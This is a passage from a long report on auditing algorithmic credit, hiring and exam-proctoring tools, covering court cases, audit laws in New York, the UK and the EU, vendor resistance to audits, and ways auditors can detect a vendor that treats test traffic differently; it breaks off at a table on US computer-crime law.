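In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched OpenSCHUFA, a campaign to investigate SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. The two groups asked people to request their own records, as data-protection law allows, and donate copies. Journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donations and found that some people had poor ratings but no negative entries on file, and that different versions of SCHUFA's score could rate the same person differently.

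As with Schellmann's interviews in German, single cases can show that something happens but not how often. Donors also choose to take part, which can make unusual scores look common. Suppose 2% of the population has a puzzling score, and those people are ten times as likely as others to donate. They would then make up about 17% of the donors:

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The same problem can distort comparisons between groups. If young men donate out of curiosity and older women donate mainly after a bank has refused them, the donated records will make SCHUFA look biased against older women even if it is not. Weighting the sample to match the population's age and sex would not solve this, because the two groups would still have different reasons for donating. Donated records also seldom show whether the person later repaid a loan, which an auditor needs to know to test the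 score's accuracy.

### The right to an explanation

SCHUFA had long argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. The case concerned a woman who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it. That law restricts such decisions and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

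In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court explained what this information must include. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of her personal data had been used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

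An explanation of a credit score can help someone find an error, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. It can also give an auditor a claim to test. If a bureau tells one donor that moving house lowered her score, but another donor with a nearly identical file moved and his score didn't change, the auditor has reason to ask for more information. But an explanation of one score doesn't show selection rates or accuracy, and it relies on the company's own description of how its model works.

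An auditor could learn more by combining many explanations. If a score were a starting value plus ten factors, each multiplied by a fixed weight, an auditor could in principle work out all 11 unknown numbers from the exact data and scores of 11 suitably varied people. Models in which factors interact would require far more records, and any change to the model during collection would invalidate the calculation.

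### Fair lending since 2025

In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The CFPB had already warned in 2012 that this variable could reduce minority borrowers' access to credit and raise their costs, as the Student Borrower Protection Center noted in its report on Upstart.

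At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Without disparate-impact liability, a lender whose model produced a gap between groups would have no duty under the act to look for a less discriminatory model. States can still enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did.

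Researchers have also begun to test language models as loan underwriters. This removes the main obstacle to inventing borrowers, because researchers can write the credit file into the prompt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to avoid bias largely removed the gap in approvals.

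Vohra and Ravikiran included loan decisions in their 2026 test of five newer models and found no significant racial gaps in those decisions. Better models may explain the difference from Bowen and colleagues' results, but so may the studies' different prompts and signals of race. Both studies tested general-purpose models, not a lender's finished product. Bowen and colleagues could not check whether the models' decisions were accurate, because the public mortgage data they used do not record who repaid.

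## What can regulators and courts compel, and has it worked?

Bank examiners have long been able to inspect lenders' records. Employers faced no such routine scrutiny until July 2023, when New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What New York City requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, it meets this test only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

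The law applies if an employer gives the software's score 50% of the weight, and the interview and a recruiter's reading of the résumé 25% each. It no longer applies if the employer changes the weights to 40% for the score, 40% for the interview and 20% for the résumé, although low scores may still eliminate the same candidates.

An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer or vendor may pay the auditor, but the auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for either company or have a direct financial interest in it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race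 is unknown. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the scores predict job performance.

When a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Because impact ratios depend on the cut-off, a tool that looks fair at the median can still show a large gap among the few applicants an employer interviews.

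Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

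Employers can share an audit based on data that a vendor has pooled from many customers. An employer qualifies if it has contributed its records or has never used the tool, so a new customer's published ratios may not include any of its applicants. Pooling makes sense for small employers, whose own numbers would be too noisy to interpret, but it can hide gaps in individual jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

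### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to post, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one the law doesn't apply to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

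Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools in use are fair, because an employer with a poor result has more reason to drop the tool, change its weight or say nothing. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 70 get good results and 30 get bad ones. If 14 of the 70 publish but only 1 of the 30 does, 14 of the 15 published audits will show good results, even though 30% of all the tools had a problem.

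Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their own exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter requirements. However, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), an auditing firm's account of building software to automate these audits, lists similar challenges, including data reliability and the range of demographic groups covered.

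### Who checks the employers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

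The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These are only potential violations because the state auditors, like Wright's students, had difficulty telling whether the law applied. Still, the difference suggests that the city's checks were superficial.

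The department has a partial defence, because it had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that software scored them are also unlikely to complain. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

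Employers also have a defence, since one whose recruiters read every application may honestly conclude that its software falls outside the law. Publishing a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while an employer that publishes nothing runs little risk of a fine. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with every day of unlawful use counted separately. If the city notices, thirty days of using an unaudited tool could therefore cost up to $44,000.

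### Inspections in Britain

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted in full or in part, according to its November 2024 report, *AI tools in recruitment*.

Its staff found practices that a New York audit would not cover. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking.

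The ICO told companies that guesses about people's demographic traits are not accurate enough for monitoring bias, although Upstart's monitor had to rely on similar guesses. Under the ICO's approach, a vendor has to ask candidates for this information and accept that some will refuse.

The companies consented to these inspections, although the ICO has legal power to inspect those that refuse. The ICO did not name the companies or publish their error rates or impact ratios, so an employer can't use its report to choose between products. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the ICO's framework for AI audits as covering an organisation's procedures, processes, records and activities. Such an audit can help find a filter that should not exist, but it does not establish whether a score measures anything.

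The audits left out generative AI and AI that processes biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. In June 2025 the ICO announced that it would next examine how employers and recruitment platforms make automated decisions. The ICO's 2024 report records what vendors agreed to do, and a second inspection of the same companies would show whether they did it.

### What the EU will require

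The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it filters or evaluates job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, or monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026, the date given in older papers, to 2 December 2027.

Vendors will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They will also have to design the system to log its operation automatically. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system is used to make decisions about them. The auditors in Barcelona lacked such logs and could not tell whether software or staff had caused the gaps in shortlists.

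Vendors of hiring, credit and proctoring systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. National authorities will be able to demand the documentation and training data, and the source code under stricter conditions. Researchers and applicants get much less information. Vendors must enter basic information in a public database, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

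Employers will find New York's loophole harder to use in Europe. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals, so an employer could not avoid the Act's duties by giving a personality score slightly less weight. However, those duties will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date.

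Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job candidates. A video interview product that scored nervousness would be illegal. Proctoring software can still flag a student for looking away, but not for seeming anxious. A vendor that scores the Big Five from video could argue that the ban does not cover its product, because traits such as conscientiousness are not emotions. A regulator would then need access to the model to find out whether it inferred emotions to produce the trait score.

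### Mobley v. Workday

Courts can force a company to produce evidence even where no law requires an audit. The main test of this in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's recruiting software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none of them. The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports a result such as "strong" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

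Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that it was an employment agency and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. But she allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that she relied partly on the number and timing of the rejections, some of which arrived within an hour or outside business hours.

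At this stage Lin had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible, and the number of rejections would not prove much at trial. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. But for an applicant with a 2% chance each time, the probability of getting no offer is 13%, and a system this large must have many such applicants. The speed of the rejections is better evidence of automation, though it could have been a simple rule, such as one based on a question about work permits.

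In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) reasoned that they shared a common question, whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on older applicants. The answer did not depend on how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The standard was again low, and the order's only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. More than 15,000 people joined.

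### What discovery produced

To answer Lin's question, an expert would need the scores, the applicants' ages, each employer's settings and the outcome of each application. Discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, is supposed to supply these. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to hand over. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order.

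| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests served to provide legal advice |
| Records of applicants to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce, and its federal contractor documents | Granted | Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring |

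Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the bias tests. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising the tests in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning them was not enough. Workday can therefore cite its tests in public while keeping the results from the people suing it. Weeks after the ruling, the company told Reuters that "we rigorously test our products" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

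Privilege does not normally protect the facts behind legal advice. PYMNTS, summarising an article by three lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. With suitable data, the plaintiffs' expert could run new tests without seeing the old ones. Beeler also gave weight to Workday's not having submitted its test data to a regulator. A law requiring vendors to file their tests would therefore make it harder to defend keeping them secret.

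Under the ruling on customers' records, the plaintiffs had to subpoena the employers, because Workday's contract says that customers own their data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some employers told them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged the two sides to work it out. Bommasani and colleagues got 4.2 million pymetrics applications by agreement, a far more complete dataset than these plaintiffs could get with a court's help.

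The plaintiffs' lawyers also contributed to the problem. A week before their January 2026 deadline to seek class certification, they asked for six more months, blaming late and incomplete evidence from Workday. Lin said the record suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### The motion to break up the case

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and moved to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It also says that two different companies built the three features and that each employer decides whether to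 switch them on.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it. This is a serious weakness in an age case, because an impact ratio compares the pass rates of older and younger applicants, and the 15,000 people who joined supply neither rate. If the records include graduation dates, an expert could use them to estimate ages, with some error, as auditors of lenders estimate race from surnames.

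Workday also makes a much weaker argument from the plaintiffs' declarations, which report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their declarations cannot show whether the feature made rejection more likely. If employers with the feature on rejected 95% of older applicants and those with it off rejected 85%, the plaintiffs would still describe both in the same way. The figures do help Workday on a narrower point, since fewer than one in five of those employers had enabled a disputed feature.

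Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few could afford to subpoena employers and hire an expert over one job. She has not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Even a win for the plaintiffs might be overturned on appeal. Lin has ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. Federal appeals courts for two other regions have ruled the opposite, so Workday has a realistic chance of overturning it later. The other claims depend less on that dispute. In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises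 signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* do not need to prove discrimination. The case was filed in a California state court in January 2026 and is now in federal court. Two job applicants argue that Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, is in effect a credit bureau for workers. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes their claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". The company also allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

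The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to sell reports on them, including reports for hiring. If Eightfold's scores are such reports, employers must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining one and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would also have to investigate any information in the report that an applicant disputes.

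Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it makes software that employers use internally, and that the law does not cover the analysis of information that applicants themselves provide, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. That reasonably describes a program that only compares a submitted résumé with a job posting, but it fits less well if the company adds information of its own. The complaint alleges that Eightfold compiles data from social media and other online sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The case may therefore depend largely on where the information behind the scores came from, which discovery could establish.

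A victory would give auditors a new source of data, because applicants could collect their reports and donate them, as Germans did with their credit records. The sample would again depend on who chose to donate. Applicants might also not see their scores through the Act's general right to see one's file, which has an exception for "risk scores or predictors". They might have to rely on the separate rule that employers must provide a copy of the report before a rejection. The right to dispute errors would be harder to use against predictions than against facts, since an applicant can prove that a report lists the wrong employer but would find it hard to prove that she is not an introvert.

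The CFPB, which helps enforce the Act, took a view close to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular on scores used in hiring. It withdrew the circular in May 2025.

### After the federal retreat

A federal agency can get evidence that private plaintiffs struggle to reach. The EEOC can investigate an employer and subpoena its records before anyone files a lawsuit, and can do so across many employers that use the same vendor. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted. After President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the agency told its staff to close pending charges based only on that theory.

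Rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the main federal statute on employment discrimination in 1991 and the order did not repeal that law. But they now have to find the evidence themselves. They get discovery only if a judge first decides that their allegations are plausible, and an applicant who has seen only a rejection email has little to allege. Intentional discrimination remains a federal priority, but that theory is hard to apply to a model that never receives an applicant's race or age.

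Beeler ordered Workday to produce documents from a programme under which federal contractors analysed their own hiring by race and sex. Trump revoked the executive order behind most of that programme in January 2025, so plaintiffs who sue over later years will have fewer of these records to request.

States have taken over some of the regulation. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The data should therefore still exist if a court orders an employer to produce it, though the rule doesn't give outsiders access. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a new one in May 2026.

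Connecticut's new law addresses the problems in *Mobley* more directly. Since October 2026 an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. Mills reports that from October 2027 employers must also disclose a tool's purpose, its trade name, the categories of data it uses and how it assesses people. The law covers a tool whose output "meaningfully alters" a decision, which is harder to avoid than New York's test of whether the score outweighs every other factor. An applicant who knows the product's name can show which vendor's software the employer used, but not what score it gave.

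Connecticut's human rights commission may also consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to reveal their tests, because a company generally can't use test results in its defence while claiming privilege over them. An employer with bad results could still keep them private, so the commission would need to view employers that disclose no testing with some suspicion.

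## How do vendors resist audits, and what protects auditors?

By claiming legal privilege, Workday kept its bias tests from the people suing it. Other vendors have sued critics, restricted what customers may do with their software, or released an audit on terms that made it hard to discuss. The best-documented of these lawsuits is Proctorio's against a university employee who had not tested its scores.

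### Proctorio v. Linkletter

In June 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, began publicly criticising Proctorio over its treatment of a student who had complained. To learn more about the software, he created a test course with no students and listed himself as its instructor, which gave him access to the company's Help Centre. The training videos there were unlisted on YouTube, so only someone with the link could find them. In August he posted links to seven of them on Twitter.

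Proctorio disabled the links and sued Linkletter on 1 September for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. The next day, without notifying him, it obtained an injunction barring him from downloading or sharing information from its online platform. Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, told Feathers (2020) in *An Exam Surveillance Company Is Trying to Silence Critics With Lawsuits*, "We are not after money; we do not want to silence critics." Olsen said Linkletter might have shown students how to get around the software.

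Linkletter asked the court to dismiss Proctorio's lawsuit under British Columbia's Protection of Public Participation Act, which exists to end lawsuits that stifle public debate. He first had to show that the case arose from something he had expressed on a matter of public interest. Proctorio then had to show grounds to believe that its claim had substantial merit and that he had no valid defence. It also had to show harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting his posts.

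In March 2022 Justice Milman dismissed two minor parts of the claim and let the rest continue. In *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, Justice Fenlon (2023) upheld that decision for a unanimous appeal court. Both judges accepted that exam surveillance was a matter of public interest, and Milman found that much of the information in the videos was already public. But he found that Linkletter could have made his criticisms without linking to the videos, and that he seemed to know they were confidential. Linkletter had encouraged others to sign on as instructors, using "a computer you can torch".

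The evidence of harm was thin. Milman saw only a theoretical risk that students would learn to evade the software or that competitors would copy it. He did accept that Linkletter had caused harm by weakening the barrier between material for instructors and material for everyone else. That harm was enough because Proctorio did not yet have to prove that it would win.

The Act is meant to provide a quick way out of a lawsuit, but the first hearing took place 17 months after Proctorio sued. Headlines in *Stories tagged "Proctorio"* (2025), from the university's student newspaper, The Ubyssey, record three postponements. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear Linkletter's appeal in January 2024 (*Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, 2024). In November 2025, the two sides agreed to dismiss the lawsuit. The terms are confidential, but both sides said that no money changed hands, according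 to *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit* (Friesen, 2025).

An injunction remains in place, but Milman narrowed it in 2022 to materials from the Help Centre and Proctorio's training site. Linkletter wrote then that he no longer had to worry about discussing how the software worked. According to Downes (2025), Linkletter believes the injunction does not stop him from doing anything he wants to do. No court decided whether he had broken the law, or whether sharing a link to an unlisted video counts as publishing it, a question Fenlon called novel.

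Milman denied that Proctorio had sued to silence criticism, but a lawsuit can deter other critics whatever its motive. Linkletter said the case had cost "my life savings ten times over", with donors and a staff association paying once his own money ran out. If a researcher thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend, the expected cost is $10,000, more than three times what Rhea and colleagues paid for their subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal.

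Copyright complaints can get criticism taken offline without a judge's involvement. US law protects websites from liability if they promptly remove material after a complaint, so many remove it before checking whether the complaint is valid. Proctorio used this procedure against tweets in which Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, linked to short excerpts of its code. EFF sued the company on his behalf and called the settlement a victory for fair use, the rule that permits limited copying for purposes such as criticism. In a joint statement published by Proctorio, Johnson accepted that some of his comments had been imprecise, and both parties acknowledged that some face-detection algorithms are less accurate for people of colour.

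### Contracts that forbid testing

A vendor's terms of service can block an audit. Some terms, such as LinkedIn's, prohibit false identities, which rules out sock-puppet accounts. Others prohibit automated queries or any use of the product to evaluate it. Some also restrict publication, as with Oracle, which has long required customers to get permission before publishing benchmark tests of its database software.

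Courts do not always uphold restrictions on publication. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the wording because it was deceptive. The ruling concerned that wording and did not make every such clause unenforceable.

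A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. A researcher who gets scores from an employer may never have accepted the vendor's terms, but the employer has, and may breach them by sharing the scores. In Linkletter's case, the parties disputed whether he had accepted Proctorio's terms before he saw the videos. The judges still allowed the confidentiality claim to continue, partly because he could see the videos only through his university role. An auditor who borrows a customer's login could face the same argument.

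### HireVue's commissioned audit

A vendor can also welcome an audit and then control what the public learns from it. In January 2021 HireVue released the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil. The audit covered only one use of HireVue's products, pre-built assessments for early-career applicants. Software used recorded interviews and games to score applicants on eight competencies, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and human reviewers considered the rest.

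ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) openly describes the limits of its HireVue audit. The auditors reviewed the company's documentation and interviewed its staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants about how the assessments might fail. They did not cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales. On validity, they asked whether the software reproduced the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and concluded that it did, but they did not ask whether those scores predicted job performance. ORCAA described HireVue's tests for adverse impact but published no impact ratios, and it relied on the company's own account of its progress on fixes.

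One of those fixes needed an independent check. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little for the software to score. Minority applicants gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know", so more of their videos went to reviewers. HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in referrals. But if the software gives short answers low scores, minority applicants could be rejected more often instead. ORCAA reported no figures on whether this happened.

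HireVue's public account of ORCAA's audit was broader than the audit itself. HireVue (2021) called the assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. HireVue also quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments", and had limited its findings to the use it examined. HireVue defended its choice in The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), saying the audited assessment overlapped substantially with those most of its candidates take.

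Readers could not easily compare the two accounts. They had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted, that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. He explained that he could not quote the report to support this because he had agreed not to share it.

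HireVue announced the end of its facial analysis on the same day, but the audit did not cause that decision. The company had stopped using the feature in new assessments in March 2020, a month before the audit began, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Older models kept their visual features until their annual review, and in December 2020 ORCAA described the phase-out as still under way.

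HireVue said in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that it dropped visual analysis because software had become much better at analysing language, so visual data added little predictive power. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, noted that the announcement came a year after it had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. Both the research and the criticism may have influenced the decision. If the research was right, the company lost little accuracy by dropping its most controversial feature.

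### Could a vendor recognise a test?

A vendor could also resist without the auditor noticing, by letting the audit proceed and giving the auditor better results than its customers get. Humantic AI could have done this, since it identified its auditors after a week. No published audit appears to have caught a hiring, proctoring or credit vendor doing it, but companies in other industries have done it. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on their full pollution controls only during those tests. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had identified city officials who were investigating it and shown them a version of its app with cars that did not exist.

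A vendor could recognize an audit of its scoring software from an account with a university email address or payment card, inputs from a public dataset, or hundreds of near-identical pairs of résumés. It could then send those requests to a more carefully tested model. It could also store the first score for each résumé and return it for any close copy. Returning stored scores would make the software look perfectly stable in a perturbation study, even though two real applicants with similar qualifications could still get very different scores.

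An auditor can make tests harder for the vendor to recognize by opening some accounts without telling the vendor, spacing out matched résumés, and mixing them with ordinary ones. The auditor can test directly for special treatment by submitting the same inputs on the same day, with the same settings, through one account the vendor knows is the auditor's and one it doesn't. The vendor should be able to explain any difference in the results, but a difference doesn't prove deception, since vendors also try out new models on some customers or limit heavy users.

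Records from real use provide a stronger check. If an employer shares applications and the scores the vendor gave them, the auditor can resubmit the applications and compare the new scores with the originals. Suppose the vendor has a 1 in 20 chance of altering each score it returns to the auditor's account, independently of the others. With 59 applications, the chance of catching at least one altered score is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The comparison works only if the model has not changed in the meantime and normally returns the same score for the same input. Researchers used a similar method to expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, by measuring emissions on the road.

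### The vendors' case

Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit access. For example, outsiders with enough scores can copy a model, which justifies limiting the number of queries and the release of raw scores, especially to a competitor. But this risk does not justify suppressing an impact ratio or a correlation, which reveals almost nothing about how to build the product.

Applicants' privacy is a stronger objection. Interview recordings and exam videos show people's faces and homes, so removing names does not make them anonymous. Auditors can work on such data in a secure environment and publish only totals, as pymetrics arranged with Bommasani and colleagues. Even totals can reveal individual results when groups are small. If an employer reports that neither of its two Native American applicants passed, anyone who knows them learns their results.

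Vendors also worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. Suppose half of applicants are strong and half are weak, and 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones mention a particular certificate. An applicant who mentions it has a 75% chance of being strong. If an audit reveals that the software rewards the word and everyone adds it, that chance falls to 50%. The employer loses useful information, though it was relying on a signal that anyone could fake. The objection is more serious for proctoring, where a student who learns which movements the software ignores can use them to cheat. An auditor can reduce that risk by warning the vendor before publishing and leaving out details that would help students cheat.

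Many outside tests are small or unrealistic. Proctorio objected to the test Johnson had relied on, as it did to RTL's, because the test used no webcam images. But vendors contribute to this problem when they prohibit large-scale testing and keep their own data private. Their criticism is more convincing when they also publish a better test, as Respondus tried to do.

### What US law protects

For years, auditors' greatest legal fear was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access", and also lets companies sue. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, creating a fake jobseeker profile could be a federal crime.

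In 2016 several researchers, including Christian Sandvig, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, wanted to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington decided that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. This made the planned research legal, so the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected it. The ruling does not bind other courts.

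The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. It left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too.

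In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges based only on breaches of terms of service, and cited fictional accounts on hiring websites as an example. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it. The table shows how the legal risk varies with what an auditor does.

| What the auditor does | Risk under the federal computer-crime law | Other legal risks |
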